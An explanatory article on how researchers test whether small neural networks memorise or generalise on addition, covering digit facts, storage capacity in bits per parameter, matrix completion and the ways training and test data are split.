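# Testing whether small neural networks generalise or memorise: what simple arithmetic can and cannot show

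## What it means to memorise or to generalise when adding

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training a network means running examples through it and gradually changing the parameters until the outputs match the right answers. The network may do this by *memorising* the training examples, which means relying on associations specific to them that do not help with new examples. It may instead *generalise*, which means it also gives the right answers for examples that were not in the training data.

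To find out which has happened, researchers keep some examples out of training and use them only for testing. These examples make up the held-out set. Much of this work uses addition and small networks, with anything from a few thousand parameters to about ten million. Addition then serves as a probe task, a simple task that shows what a network has learned. (A linear probe is something else: a simple classifier that researchers fit to a network's internal activations, to see whether it can recover some quantity from them.)

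### One sum in a small transformer

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, trained networks on lines of text such as "128+367=495". Their main network is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with about 10.6 million parameters. It processes text in units called tokens. Here each character is one token, so "128+367=" is eight tokens. The thirteen possible tokens are the ten digits, the plus sign, the equals sign and the line break. The network turns each token into a list of 384 numbers, passes the lists through six layers that combine information from different positions, and outputs a probability for each of the thirteen tokens coming next.

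The right next symbol is 4. An untrained network spreads its probability roughly evenly across the symbols, so the 4 gets about one chance in thirteen. The loss measures the error as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right symbol. It is about 2.6 for one in thirteen, about 0.1 for 90%, and zero for certainty. A training step computes the average loss over a batch of examples and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Lee and colleagues typically ran 5,000 such steps on 10,000 sums. After training, the network produces its answer one digit at a time. It outputs a 4, which is added to the input, then continues "128+367=4" with a 9, and so on until it outputs a line break.

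In 128+367=495, the leading 4 is hard to write first because the hundreds digits add up to 4, but a carry from the right would make it a 5. For example, 128+371 is 499 and 128+372 is 500, so changing the last digit of the question by one changes every digit of the answer. Lee and colleagues prove that any procedure that writes the leading digit first needs access to all the digits of both numbers from the start. They also trained networks on reversed answers ("128+367=594"), where each output digit depends on only two input digits and a carry. With 10,000 sums, accuracy stalled a little above 85% in the ordinary order but reached practically 100% in the reversed order. Whether a network appears to generalise can therefore depend on how the same sums are written.

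Those percentages use exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if every digit is right. The answer 494 scores zero, although two of its three digits are correct. For this reason, Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, measure accuracy on single tokens and on whole answers separately. The gap between the two measures widens as answers get longer. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) applies exact match to ten-digit addition, where answers can have eleven digits. A network that got each digit right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would score only about 90% on eleven-digit answers.

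Chance also affects the result, because training starts from random parameter values and usually takes the examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so repeating a run with other seeds shows how much the result depends on chance. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016), on an earlier type of network, reports that an occasional seed produced a model that generalised better than the rest. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues repeated most of their experiments with three seeds.

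### A table with one cell missing

The smallest useful case is the table of single-digit sums. Here is the whole of it, with the cell for 5+9 hidden.

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
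| **4** | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| **5** | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | **?** |
| **6** | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| **7** | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| **8** | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| **9** | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 |

A lookup table that holds every sum of two single digits except 5+9 has 99 entries and no answer for the missing one. If it falls back on a neighbouring entry, it returns 13 or 15. More than one rule gives the correct answer, 14. One rule counts up nine from five. Another follows the diagonal of the table that contains 6+8, 7+7 and 8+6, which all equal 14.

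*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) shows how a network can work out that 5+9 is 14 without anything that looks like counting. Its toy network assigns each number a point in space, adds the two points, and passes the result to a decoder, which turns it into an answer. Suppose the network has learned from training that 6+8 is 14. If the points for the numbers are evenly spaced along a line, the points for 5 and 9 add up to the same place as the points for 6 and 8, so the decoder receives the same input and again answers 14. If the points are scattered, 5 and 9 add up to some other place, where training has not taught the decoder what to answer.

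A network can also fill the gap at 5+9 by treating the order of the two numbers as irrelevant and using the answer to the mirror cell, 9+5. Liu and colleagues prevent this in their toy experiments by counting 5+9 and 9+5 as one example, which leaves 55 distinct examples in the table. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) found that a network generalised when they split a larger table at random, but not when they kept every mirror pair on the same side of the split and changed nothing else.

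### Two hundred facts

Whether a network has memorised or generalised depends on the level at which one describes it. The school method of addition needs three things in each column: a digit from each number and the incoming carry, which is 0 or 1. That makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations, each with one output digit and one outgoing carry. The sum 128+367 uses three of them:

- 8 and 7 with no carry give 5, carry 1
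- 2 and 6 with a carry give 9, carry 0
- 1 and 3 with no carry give 4, carry 0

The numbers from 0 to 999 form a million ordered pairs. A system can add every pair correctly, including pairs it has never seen, if it has stored 200 facts (the sum of each pair of digits, with and without an incoming carry) and can line up the columns and pass the carry along. Such a system generalises perfectly to whole sums, even though it only looks up memorised answers for the digits.

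Schoolchildren add in much the same way. *Learning Solving Procedure for Artificial Neural Network* (2017) takes as its model children who memorise the single-digit tables, then work out 738+859 as 8+9, 3+5 with a carry, and 7+8. A child who adds this way has not memorised the answer to 738+859. *Effects of Working Memory, Strategy Use, and Single-Step Mental Addition*, a study of Chinese elementary pupils, found that children who answered single-step additions faster were also faster at multi-step ones. This correlation is consistent with children using memorised facts in longer calculations, but cannot establish that they do.

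Knowing the addition facts is not enough, because a carry may have to pass through several digits. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) describes an earlier one-layer model that reached 99% accuracy and got sums like 045+046 right, but gave 901 instead of 1001 for 555+446. It carried from the units to the tens, but not from the tens to the hundreds. A run of digit positions through which one carry passes is called a carry chain, and this model failed on chains of two or more. It had generalised a slightly wrong rule for addition rather than memorising its training sums.

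Although a table of 200 entries suffices, a given network may not use it. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found something close to the school method in small transformers, with one layer mostly adding digits in the same position and the next handling the carry. Maltoni and Ferrara worked with binary numbers, where the table has only eight rows, and argue that their network instead converts the digits into an internal value and computes with that.

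We can't say whether a network memorised or generalised without specifying what it stored and what was new in the test. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes the contrast in terms of compression. A lookup table grows with the number of examples, while a compressed description grows only with the complexity of the regularity behind them. Pure memorisation is the limiting case, with no compression, and real systems often compress only partly. A network that computes sums from 200 stored digit facts is therefore far from pure memorisation, unlike one that stores a million sums.

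Right answers on *trained* examples need the same care. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a model whose training text included the value of 2 to the power of 100. If the model later produces that number, it may have stored or computed it, and the output is the same either way. They therefore define memorisation as the information, measured in bits, that a model holds about its particular dataset beyond what it holds about the general process that produced the data. The upper limit is the network's capacity, which is the amount of arbitrary information its parameters can store.

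### Numbers as symbols and numbers as digits

Many of the best-known results come from a different kind of addition, modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. A clock face works this way, since five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. Power and colleagues used 97 as the fixed number, so 60 + 50 gives 13. The complete table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 cells. Each of the 97 numbers is a single token, so the answer is too.

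Giving each number its own symbol removes the digits altogether. The symbol for 41 has no more in common with the symbol for 42 than with the symbol for 7, so a network has to infer any order among the numbers from the equations. Power and colleagues compare the task to a Sudoku. They also point out that multiplying the non-zero numbers modulo 97 produces the same table as adding modulo 96, with the symbols renamed, so a network cannot distinguish the two tasks.

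Ordinary digit-by-digit addition differs enough from the modular set-up that a finding from one is at most a hint about the other. It is harder in that the network has to deal with columns, carries and answers several tokens long, which the one-symbol version leaves out, as Maltoni and Ferrara note. But it is easier in that numbers share their parts. Even if 367 appears in no training sum, its digits appear in thousands. In the modular set-up, if a number is missing from every training sum, the data contain no information about its symbol, and no rule could help. The modular table also has no equivalent of the 200 facts, since there are no smaller pieces to store and recombine, so a network that fills its gaps must have found some other structure. Only digit-by-digit addition allows a test of length generalisation, meaning correct answers on numbers with more digits than any in training.

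### Why arithmetic, and what it leaves out

Addition gives researchers close control over the test. They can compute the correct answer to every question, and, as Quirke and colleagues stress, they know in advance that long carry chains are the hard part. If the numbers are small enough, they can also list every question, as Maltoni and Ferrara did when they generated all 16,384 sums of two seven-bit numbers and set aside a quarter for testing. Five-digit addition has ten billion questions. Quirke and colleagues drew new ones at every training step for networks of about ten million parameters, which rules out storing the sums one by one. Guessing also rarely succeeds. Blind guessing scores 50% on a yes-or-no task, but on sums of two numbers up to 999, the best constant answer, 999, is right for only one pair in a thousand.

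Arithmetic contains nothing that a network *has* to memorise, since every sum follows the rule of addition. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) contrasts addition with facts such as the capital of France, which no rule can produce. English verbs mix the two cases, since "jumped" follows a rule and "went" does not. In the paper's model, some of the training labels come from a rule and the others are random, and a good learner must apply the rule to new inputs while also recalling the random labels. For addition, storing whole sums is always a poor substitute for the rule, but this judgement doesn't carry over to language, where the task often requires storage.

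### Three outcomes that look alike

The simplest explanation for a low score on the held-out set is that the network has failed to fit its training data, and so has neither memorised nor generalised. Detecting this requires checking the training accuracy as well. The network may be too small, or its settings may be bad. It may also be undertrained, meaning that training stopped when more training or better training settings would still have changed the result.

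Memorisation usually means fitting the training examples without generalising. Power and colleagues saw it on the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, where their networks learned the training cells of the table but never filled in the hidden ones, even when trained on 95% of the table. Perfect training accuracy alone is little evidence that a network has generalised, since networks can fit random answers too. Generalisation also depends on the amount of data, and the data threshold is the number of distinct training examples at which held-out accuracy first reaches a set level. The length of training matters too. Liu and colleagues count a run as memorisation if training accuracy passes 90% within 100,000 steps and held-out accuracy does not. With a longer limit, some such runs would turn out to be grokking, which is generalisation that arrives long after the network has fitted its training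 examples.

The remaining outcome is generalisation only within the trained range. Lee and colleagues' networks added unseen three-digit numbers correctly but failed on four-digit ones. Given 8465+3541, one network that had learned to write out its working dropped a digit from each number, then correctly added 846+351 to get 1197. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the networks learned a mapping that holds for the trained lengths, which is more than memorisation but less than a flexible algorithm.

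A network can learn to add numbers longer than those it was trained on. *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (2025) reports on a very small recurrent network, a type that applies the same parameters at each position in turn. After training on three-digit sums, it was nearly perfect up to six digits and still highly accurate at ten. The paper attributes this to the reuse of parameters and the way the problem was presented to the network, so the result reflects the set-up as much as the network.

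Length is also only one part of coverage, which means what parts of the input space the training data include and how densely. The Neural GPU models of 2016 trained on 20-digit numbers and then got more than 99% of random test sums right with numbers of up to 100 digits. They still failed when a single carry had to pass through many positions, which random sums almost never require.

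## What can be worked out before any network is trained

Calculations done by hand can rule out some explanations of a network's score before training. One compares how much information the network can hold with how much is in the answers it would have to store. Another determines which held-out answers follow from the training answers, and under what assumptions about the underlying rule.

### How much a network can store

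A computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, commonly 16 or 32. A network with P parameters of 32 bits each has at most 2^(32P) possible settings, so it can hold at most 32P bits of information. Morris and colleagues prove that the amount a network memorises about its dataset, as they define memorisation, can't exceed the information in its trained parameters. Neither longer training nor a better training method can raise this limit.

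Trained networks store much less. Researchers measure how much by training networks on random data, which follow no rule and so can be predicted only by storing them. Morris and colleagues used sequences of 64 tokens, each picked at random from 2,048 possibilities. Since 2,048 is 2 to the power of 11, each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 704. If the trained network gives the right token a probability of one half, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the network has stored the other 10. Adding up the stored bits over the whole dataset gives the total. As the dataset grows, this total rises and then levels off at the network's capacity.

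Morris and colleagues found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter in networks with about 80,000 parameters or more. The average was 3.51 bits with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit ones. Doubling the size of each parameter doubles the hard limit on what it can store, but it raised the measured capacity by only 9%. Most of the extra bits therefore did not serve as storage.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, applied the same method to smaller transformers, with roughly 5,500 to 20,700 parameters, and got about 0.785 bits per parameter. Several differences between the experiments could account for the gap:

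- Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps. Song and Ye stopped when the loss had not improved for 100 passes through the data, and after 5,000 passes at the latest.
- Song and Ye used strong weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters during training, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Both make it harder for a network to hold on to arbitrary details.
- Each of their random examples had four input tokens but only one label to learn, worth about 6.8 bits, whereas Morris and colleagues' networks had to predict every token in a sequence.

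The two experiments differ in all these ways, so we can't tell from the figures alone how much each difference contributes. Song and Ye wanted to know the capacity of the kind of network they used for modular arithmetic, under the same settings. The figure of 0.785 is appropriate for that purpose, but it doesn't apply to all small transformers.

Other measurements confirm that the training procedure matters a lot. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to memorise random "subject, relation, object" facts. They tuned the training settings heavily and allowed up to 40,000 passes through the data. The smallest networks that memorised everything held 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on datasets of 1,560 facts or more, and 0.72 to 1.80 on smaller datasets. They also cite earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who measured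 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact and 1 bit after 100.

Tuning alone changed the apparent scaling law. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the number of parameters needed (excluding the table of token vectors) grew faster than the number of facts. With full tuning, on the same architecture and data, it grew far more slowly than the number of facts.

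Papers also differ in what they count as memorised. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, count a random 100-bit sequence as memorised once the network predicts 90% of its bits correctly, and estimate a capacity of 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. Basareh and colleagues require the network to get every fact right, while Morris and colleagues give credit for partial information about a token.

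All these figures measure what some training procedure achieved, so they are lower bounds on what the parameters could hold, as Morris and colleagues point out for their own. A network could therefore exceed one of them, and only the hard limit can prove that a network did not store something.

The hard limit on memorisation has to be in bits, because counting parameters alone can mislead. Basareh and colleagues cite a theorem by Kajitsuka and Sato that about √N parameters are enough for a transformer to memorise N facts. A million random yes-or-no labels carry a million bits, so a thousand parameters would each have to hold about a thousand bits to store them, and ordinary parameters hold only 32.

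### Ten-digit sums in 62 parameters

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who co-wrote *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, keeps a public leaderboard for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. In April 2026 the smallest trained entry had 62 parameters and got all 10,000 random test sums right.

A table of the sums of every pair of numbers from 0 to 9,999,999,999 has 10^10 × 10^10 = 10^20 cells. Each cell holds one of almost 20 billion possible answers, which takes about 34 bits, so the whole table would take about 3.4 × 10^21 bits. At 32 bits each, the network's 62 parameters hold at most 1,984 bits, enough for about 58 answers, so the network can't have stored the table. It also can't have passed the test by storing some of its training sums, because a random test sum has practically no chance of being among any 58.

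The 1,984 bits leave out part of the design. The leaderboard counts shared parameters once and ignores fixed position encodings, and people chose the architecture with addition in mind. However, even a one-megabyte program file would add only 8 million bits, which is negligible next to 10^21.

The calculation rules out a plain list, which would need 34 bits per cell because it ignores any pattern in the sums. A short program for addition produces the same table and takes up very little space. The network must therefore be using some compressed method, but the calculation doesn't show which one.

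One candidate is the school method, with its 200 digit facts. Each fact has 20 possible outcomes (ten digits, with or without a carry) and takes about 4.32 bits, so an unstructured list of all 200 needs about 864 bits. That is within the hard limit of 1,984 bits. However, the measured capacities suggest the list would not fit, since 62 parameters would store about 223 bits at 3.6 bits each, or about 49 bits at 0.785 bits each.

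But the digit facts also follow a pattern. The output digit and the carry depend only on the column total (the two digits plus any incoming carry), which is always between 0 and 19. A network that can compute the total needs only 20 facts, or about 86 bits.

| What the network might store | Bits as a plain list | Fits in 1,984 bits (hard limit)? | Fits in 223 bits (3.6 per parameter)? | Fits in 49 bits (0.785 per parameter)? |
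|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every ten-digit sum | 3.4 × 10^21 | no | no | no |
| The 200 digit facts | 864 | yes | no | no |
| The 20 column totals | 86 | yes | yes | no |

The last two columns are weak evidence, because 62 parameters is far fewer than in any network that Morris and colleagues or Song and Ye measured. Song and Ye fitted a straight line to their measurements, with a slope of 0.785 bits per parameter and a constant of 625 bits. At 62 parameters the line gives 674 bits, or nearly 11 per parameter, which mainly shows that the line does not hold for such small networks.

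Still, a transformer can add without a list of digit facts. Five 32-bit parameters hold only 160 bits, yet *Infinity Machine* (2026) reports a five-parameter transformer, designed by an AI agent rather than trained, that got 10,010 out of 10,010 ten-digit sums right.

### What the visible cells determine

Suppose we hide the cell for 5+7 in the table of single-digit sums and leave the other 99 visible. Any number can fill the gap without contradicting a visible cell. A table with 13 there instead of 12 differs from addition only in that cell, so a network that answers 13 can fit its training data as well as one that answers 12. The visible cells determine the hidden one only if we also assume something about the rule.

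One such assumption is that every row has a value, every column has a value, and each cell is the sum of the two. Write M(i,j) for the cell in row i and column j. Then for any other row i and any other column j,

M(5,7) = M(5,j) + M(i,7) − M(i,j)

The values of row i and column j cancel, which leaves the value of row 5 plus the value of column 7. With i = 2 and j = 3, this gives 8 + 9 − 5 = 12, and all 81 choices of i and j give the same answer. The formula does not depend on row 5 standing for the number five. It would also work on a table of 3i + 10j, so the assumption is much weaker than knowing that the rule is addition.

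An even weaker assumption concerns the table's rank. A table of numbers, or matrix, has rank 1 if it is a multiplication table, meaning that each cell is a row value times a column value. The rank of any matrix is the smallest number of multiplication tables that add up to it. The addition table, with i + j in row i and column j, is the sum of one table with i × 1 in each cell and another with 1 × j. It isn't a multiplication table itself, so its rank is 2, as Lee and colleagues note.

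Knowing only that the rank is 2 does not justify the formula above. The table of i × j + 1 also has rank 2, but its cell at (5,7) is 36, and the formula with i = 2 and j = 3 gives 16 + 15 − 7 = 24. Király, Theran and Tomioka (2012), in *The Algebraic Combinatorial Approach for Low-Rank Matrix Completion*, state the relation that does hold. In a matrix of rank 2, every block of three rows and three columns has a determinant of zero. (The determinant is a particular combination of products of the cells.) In the addition table, rows 0, 1 and 5 and columns 0, 1 and 7 give this block:

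| | 0 | 1 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| **5** | 5 | 6 | x |

Its determinant is 12 − x, so x must be 12. The weaker assumption gives the same answer but requires eight visible cells here instead of three.

Counting the free choices that each assumption leaves shows how much it contributes. A ten-by-ten table has 100 free choices if nothing is assumed about it. A table of rank 2 has 36, by Király and colleagues' formula. A table in which each cell is the sum of a row value and a column value has 19, because there are 20 values and a constant can be shifted from the rows to the columns without changing any cell. With fewer free choices, fewer visible cells can be enough to determine the rest.

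Whether the visible cells are enough also depends on their positions. Király and colleagues prove that, for almost all matrices of a given rank, the positions of the visible cells determine whether a hidden cell can be recovered, regardless of their values. *A Combinatorial Algebraic Approach for the Identifiability of Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2012) gives the condition for rank 1. Suppose each row and each column is a dot, and a line joins a row to a column wherever their shared cell is visible. The visible cells fix the whole table only if the lines join all the dots into one connected network. The same condition applies to row-plus-column tables, since replacing each cell M with 2 to the power of M turns sums into products and gives a table of rank 1.

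The addition table for 1, 2 and 3 has nine cells. Suppose five are visible: 1+1, 1+3, 2+1, 2+2 and 3+1. These connect all the rows and columns, so the other four can be worked out from them. For instance, 3+2 is (3+1) + (2+2) − (2+1), or 4 + 4 − 3 = 5.

Now suppose that the five visible cells are 1+1, 1+3, 2+2, 3+1 and 3+3. The cell for 2+2 shares no row or column with the others. We could fill in 10 for 1+2, −4 for 2+1 and adjust two more cells, and every cell would still be the sum of a row value and a column value. But if we also assume that order doesn't matter, so that 1+2 equals 2+1, the same five visible cells force both to be 3.

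### Matrix completion compared with a transformer

Matrix completion is the standard problem of filling in the hidden cells of a low-rank matrix. Lee and colleagues used it to explain why their networks' accuracy jumps suddenly as the training set grows. They took the 100-by-100 table of two-digit addition and revealed a random selection of cells. They ran a simple completion algorithm on these cells and trained their 10.6-million-parameter transformer on the same sums. Both improved sharply at about 1,500 examples, or 15% of the table.

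Under the row-plus-column assumption, 1,000 random visible cells would nearly always be enough to determine the entire table. The chance that they leave at least one row or column empty is only about half a percent, and other breaks in the connections between rows and columns are rarer still. The jump at 1,500 therefore reflects how the algorithm and the network use the data. The algorithm as printed considers only blocks of adjacent rows and columns, which may be why it needs more cells than the algebra requires.

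Lee and colleagues describe the algorithm as completing a matrix of rank 2, but the printed version uses the rule for rank 1, filling each gap so that a two-by-two block has a determinant of zero. If the neighbouring cells 6+7, 5+8 and 6+8 are visible, it computes 5+7 as 13 × 13 / 14, or about 12.07. The algorithm also counts a run as a success if every cell has been filled, whether or not the sums are right.

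This weakens the comparison less than one might expect. The row-plus-column formula uses the same three cells of each block, so it would fill the same gaps in the same order, but with correct sums, and the jump would occur at the same point. The matrix completion curve is best understood as showing when the visible cells are dense enough for the filling to spread across the table.

A more serious objection is that the match is at a single table size. Lee and colleagues ran the completion algorithm on tables with 20, 50, 100 and 500 rows, but compared it with the transformer only at 100. Their results on three-digit addition, with 1,000 rows, don't fit the analogy. A table of row values plus column values then has 1,999 free choices, and random cells need to be far more numerous than that to connect every row and column. With 2,500 random cells, about 8% of the rows would be empty. Yet when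 the answers were written in reverse, the transformer's jump came at around 2,500 sums. (These sums were not uniformly random. They favoured short numbers, which leaves even more of the rows for three-digit numbers empty.)

At that size, the network can't be completing a table with one row for each whole number. It receives the numbers as digits, and the rows for numbers with digits in common share information that matrix completion ignores. Lee and colleagues also conclude that the network works differently from matrix completion, because it could add numbers that appeared in no training sum. Those numbers would have empty rows in the table, which matrix completion can't fill in.

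Matrix completion makes a sudden jump in accuracy less surprising. It is a simple procedure that uses no rules of arithmetic, yet it also goes from failure to success over a narrow range of data sizes, once the visible cells begin to connect. The similarity between its accuracy curve and a network's is therefore poor evidence of how the network works.

### Room to memorise, and weights that training may not find

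The storage calculation was decisive for the network with 62 parameters, but it is often inconclusive for larger ones. The full table of three-digit sums has a million cells of about 11 bits each, or 11 million bits. Lee and colleagues' network could hold about 38 million bits at 3.6 bits per parameter, enough to store the table three times, but only 8.3 million at 0.785 bits per parameter, too few to store it once. On either estimate, the network could easily store the answers to its 10,000 training sums, which need only about 110,000 bits.

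The network could therefore have memorised all its training data, but with reversed answers it also got nearly all the unseen sums right. Spare capacity makes memorisation possible, but showing that it happened requires other evidence.

Song and Ye found the same with division modulo a prime number. Some of their networks had an estimated capacity well above what the training answers required, but generalised without memorising them first. For several primes, the smallest networks that learned the task had slightly fewer parameters than they should need to store the training answers at the measured capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter. This suggests that these networks had learned something more compact than a list of answers. It does not prove it, because the hard limit is 32 bits per parameter, about forty times the measured capacity.

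Similarly, a proof that a network can compute a function does not show that training will find the weights to do so. For example, someone can write down weights that make a transformer add correctly, but training may never arrive at them. Papailiopoulos therefore ranks hand-coded and trained networks separately. In April 2026, the smallest hand-coded entry had 10 parameters, and the smallest trained one had 62.

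In *ALTA*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) built a compiler that turns a program into transformer weights, and used it to construct a transformer that adds numbers by a method that doesn't depend on their length. They then examined tasks for which such weights exist but ordinary training on questions and answers fails to produce the intended behaviour. Also training the network on the program's intermediate steps produced that behaviour for some of these tasks but not others.

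This is partly because the training data may not require the whole program. Shaw and colleagues prove that if part of a program can be removed without changing any prediction on the training set, then the compiled network has parameters that can take any value without affecting those predictions. For example, if no training sum requires a carry into the thousands column, the data don't constrain a separate rule for that carry. Weights that get the carry wrong can then fit the training sums as well as weights that get it right.

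## Held-out tests and what each way of dividing the data examines

A held-out test can reveal only the mistakes a network could make on the sums in that test, so the meaning of a high score depends on how researchers divide the sums between training and testing. The most common division is random. Others withhold every sum that contains certain numbers, every sum with a certain digit in a certain position, a block of the addition table, or all numbers above a certain length. Each of these can rule out explanations for a high score that a random split cannot.

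### Random pairs

Maltoni and Ferrara randomly split the 16,384 sums of two seven-bit binary numbers into 12,288 for training and 4,096 for testing. Their 701,000-parameter transformer learned to add in fewer than 50 passes through the training data. Its accuracy on the unseen sums averaged 100% over five runs.

A network that had only stored its training sums would have no answer for any of the 4,096 test sums, so this result rules out simple storage. It doesn't show that the network learned to add, because a random test sum usually lies close to some training sum, as Maltoni and Ferrara point out. For example, 60+41 has the same answer as 59+42 and 61+40. With three quarters of the table in training, there is a 15 in 16 chance that the training set includes at least one of these two neighbours. A network could therefore score about 94% by copying the answer from a neighbouring cell on the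 same diagonal.

A random split is also easy at the level of digits. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, took the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and hid a random fifth of them. A simple program using only digit facts from the other 8,000 sums got every hidden sum right, because those 8,000 contained every fact it needed. Passing a test on a random split therefore doesn't show that a network can work out a digit fact missing from its training data.

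### Withheld numbers

A stricter split removes some numbers from training altogether. Lee and colleagues randomly picked 100, 200 or 500 numbers of up to three digits and trained on sums that contained none of them. With 500 numbers withheld, about half of the total, the network trained on reversed answers still correctly answered 100% of the sums containing withheld numbers and 99.99% of all test sums.

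Withholding 500 numbers at random rules out matrix completion and any other method that needs a separate entry for each whole number. But every digit still appears in every position in the training data, so a network can pass the test by storing digit facts separately for each column.

### A digit withheld from one position

Lee and colleagues tested this possibility by removing every training sum with a 5 in a chosen position, so 5s appeared only in the other positions. If the network had learned one way of adding digits and used it in every column, it could apply what it had learned about 5 from the other columns. If it had learned each column separately, it would have learned nothing about adding 5 in the chosen column.

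| Position with no 5 in training | Reversed answers: sums with a 5 there | Reversed answers: all sums | Ordinary answers: sums with a 5 there | Ordinary answers: all sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 66% | 93.3% | 76.7% | 85.1% |
| Tens | 94.2% | 98.9% | 78.5% | 85.4% |
| Hundreds | 85.5% | 97.2% | 83.5% | 85.7% |

The units place was the hardest. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because a mistake there also affects the columns to its left. A score of 66% is far above guessing, so the network had some way of handling an unfamiliar digit. It may have reused what it had learned in other columns, or it may have placed 5 between 4 and 6, but we can't tell which from the score.

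The overall score of 93% hides most of the problem, because only about 19% of random sums have a 5 in the units place of at least one number. If the network gets 34% of these wrong, the errors make up 6.5% of all sums. Its total error rate was 6.7%, so nearly all its mistakes were on the sums that the split was designed to test.

The split can also change which network looks better. When no digits were withheld, the network with reversed answers scored 99.97% and the one with ordinary answers scored 87%. On sums with a withheld 5 in the units place, the first scored 66% and the second 77%.

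### A withheld block of the table

Maltoni and Ferrara also tested their network on a square block of the addition table. They withheld every sum in which both numbers lie between 32 and 95, which again gave 4,096 test sums. Accuracy fell from 100% to 93.7%, or about 260 wrong answers.

The block is harder because its sums have no close neighbours in training. The cell for 64+64 is 32 rows or columns away from the nearest training cell, so copying from the next cell no longer works. Every answer in the block also occurs outside it, as 64+64 and 96+32 show, so the difficulty does not come from unfamiliar answers.

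For comparison, Maltoni and Ferrara withheld 4,096 sums whose binary digits resemble those of 1010101+0101010. Numbers with similar digits can be far apart in value (0111111 is 63 and 1111111 is 127), so these sums are scattered over the table and have training sums close to them in value. The network got all of them right. It made errors only when the withheld sums left a gap in the values, which is part of their evidence that the network computes with values rather than digits.

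A network could also fail on the square block and pass on the scattered one because of how the numbers are written in binary. The numbers from 32 to 95 are exactly those that begin with 01 or 10 when written with seven binary digits. Withholding the square block therefore removes four of the sixteen possible pairings of one number's two leading digits with the other's. A network that handled the two leading columns together, without representing the numbers' values, would have no training examples of those four pairings.

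The result is stronger evidence against the school method, because the training data still include every combination of two binary digits and a carry that can occur in each column. A network that looked up one column at a time would have every fact it needed and would get the whole block right.

### Longer numbers

None of these splits tests lengths outside the training range. Lee and colleagues trained one network on only one-digit and three-digit numbers, and it couldn't add two-digit numbers, even though that length is inside the range. Another network, trained on numbers of up to seven digits, failed on eight-digit numbers.

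A test on longer numbers changes the layout of the text as well as the arithmetic, so Shintani tested a change of layout alone. Shintani trained a very small one-layer transformer on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, written like 49+07=056, and it got 92% of them right. When the same sums were written with extra zeros, as in 049+007=0056, accuracy fell to 0.08%, averaged over five seeds. This failure came from moving the digits to new positions, so it isn't evidence about the network's arithmetic.

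Adding the padded sums to the training data raised accuracy on them to 44%, but the network still got almost no genuine three-digit sums right. The reason may be that when two numbers below 100 are added, the hundreds digit of the answer is always 0 or 1, the same as the carry. In further experiments, Shintani found that the network's hundreds digit did behave like a carry marker. Writing only the carry in the hundreds place fits every training sum but gives the wrong answer for 241+320. After successive additions of training sums, each aimed at one type of error, a somewhat larger network reached 82% on three-digit sums that carry into the thousands.

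The first network had not fully learned even its training sums, so its scores are a poor guide to how larger networks perform. But the experiment shows that a low score on longer numbers can have several causes, and that a network can get a low score even after learning all 200 digit facts.

### What the successful methods build in

Some networks can add numbers far longer than any in their training data. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, trained a network on binary numbers of up to 20 bits and found no errors when they tested it on numbers of up to 2,000 bits. The accuracy of a recurrent network trained with the same techniques fell to 73% at 25 bits and 0% at 100.

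The Neural GPU applies the same parameters at every position, so a rule for carrying that it learns at the fifth digit also applies at the thousandth. At each step, a position receives information only from nearby positions, and the number of steps grows with the length of the input.

Many transformers learn a separate vector for each position in the text. In *Position Coupling*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) instead gave digits with the same place value the same position label. In 653+049=2070, where the answer is written in reverse, the units digits 3, 9 and 2 share one label. During training the labels started from a random number, so the network also learned to use the high labels that longer sums would need.

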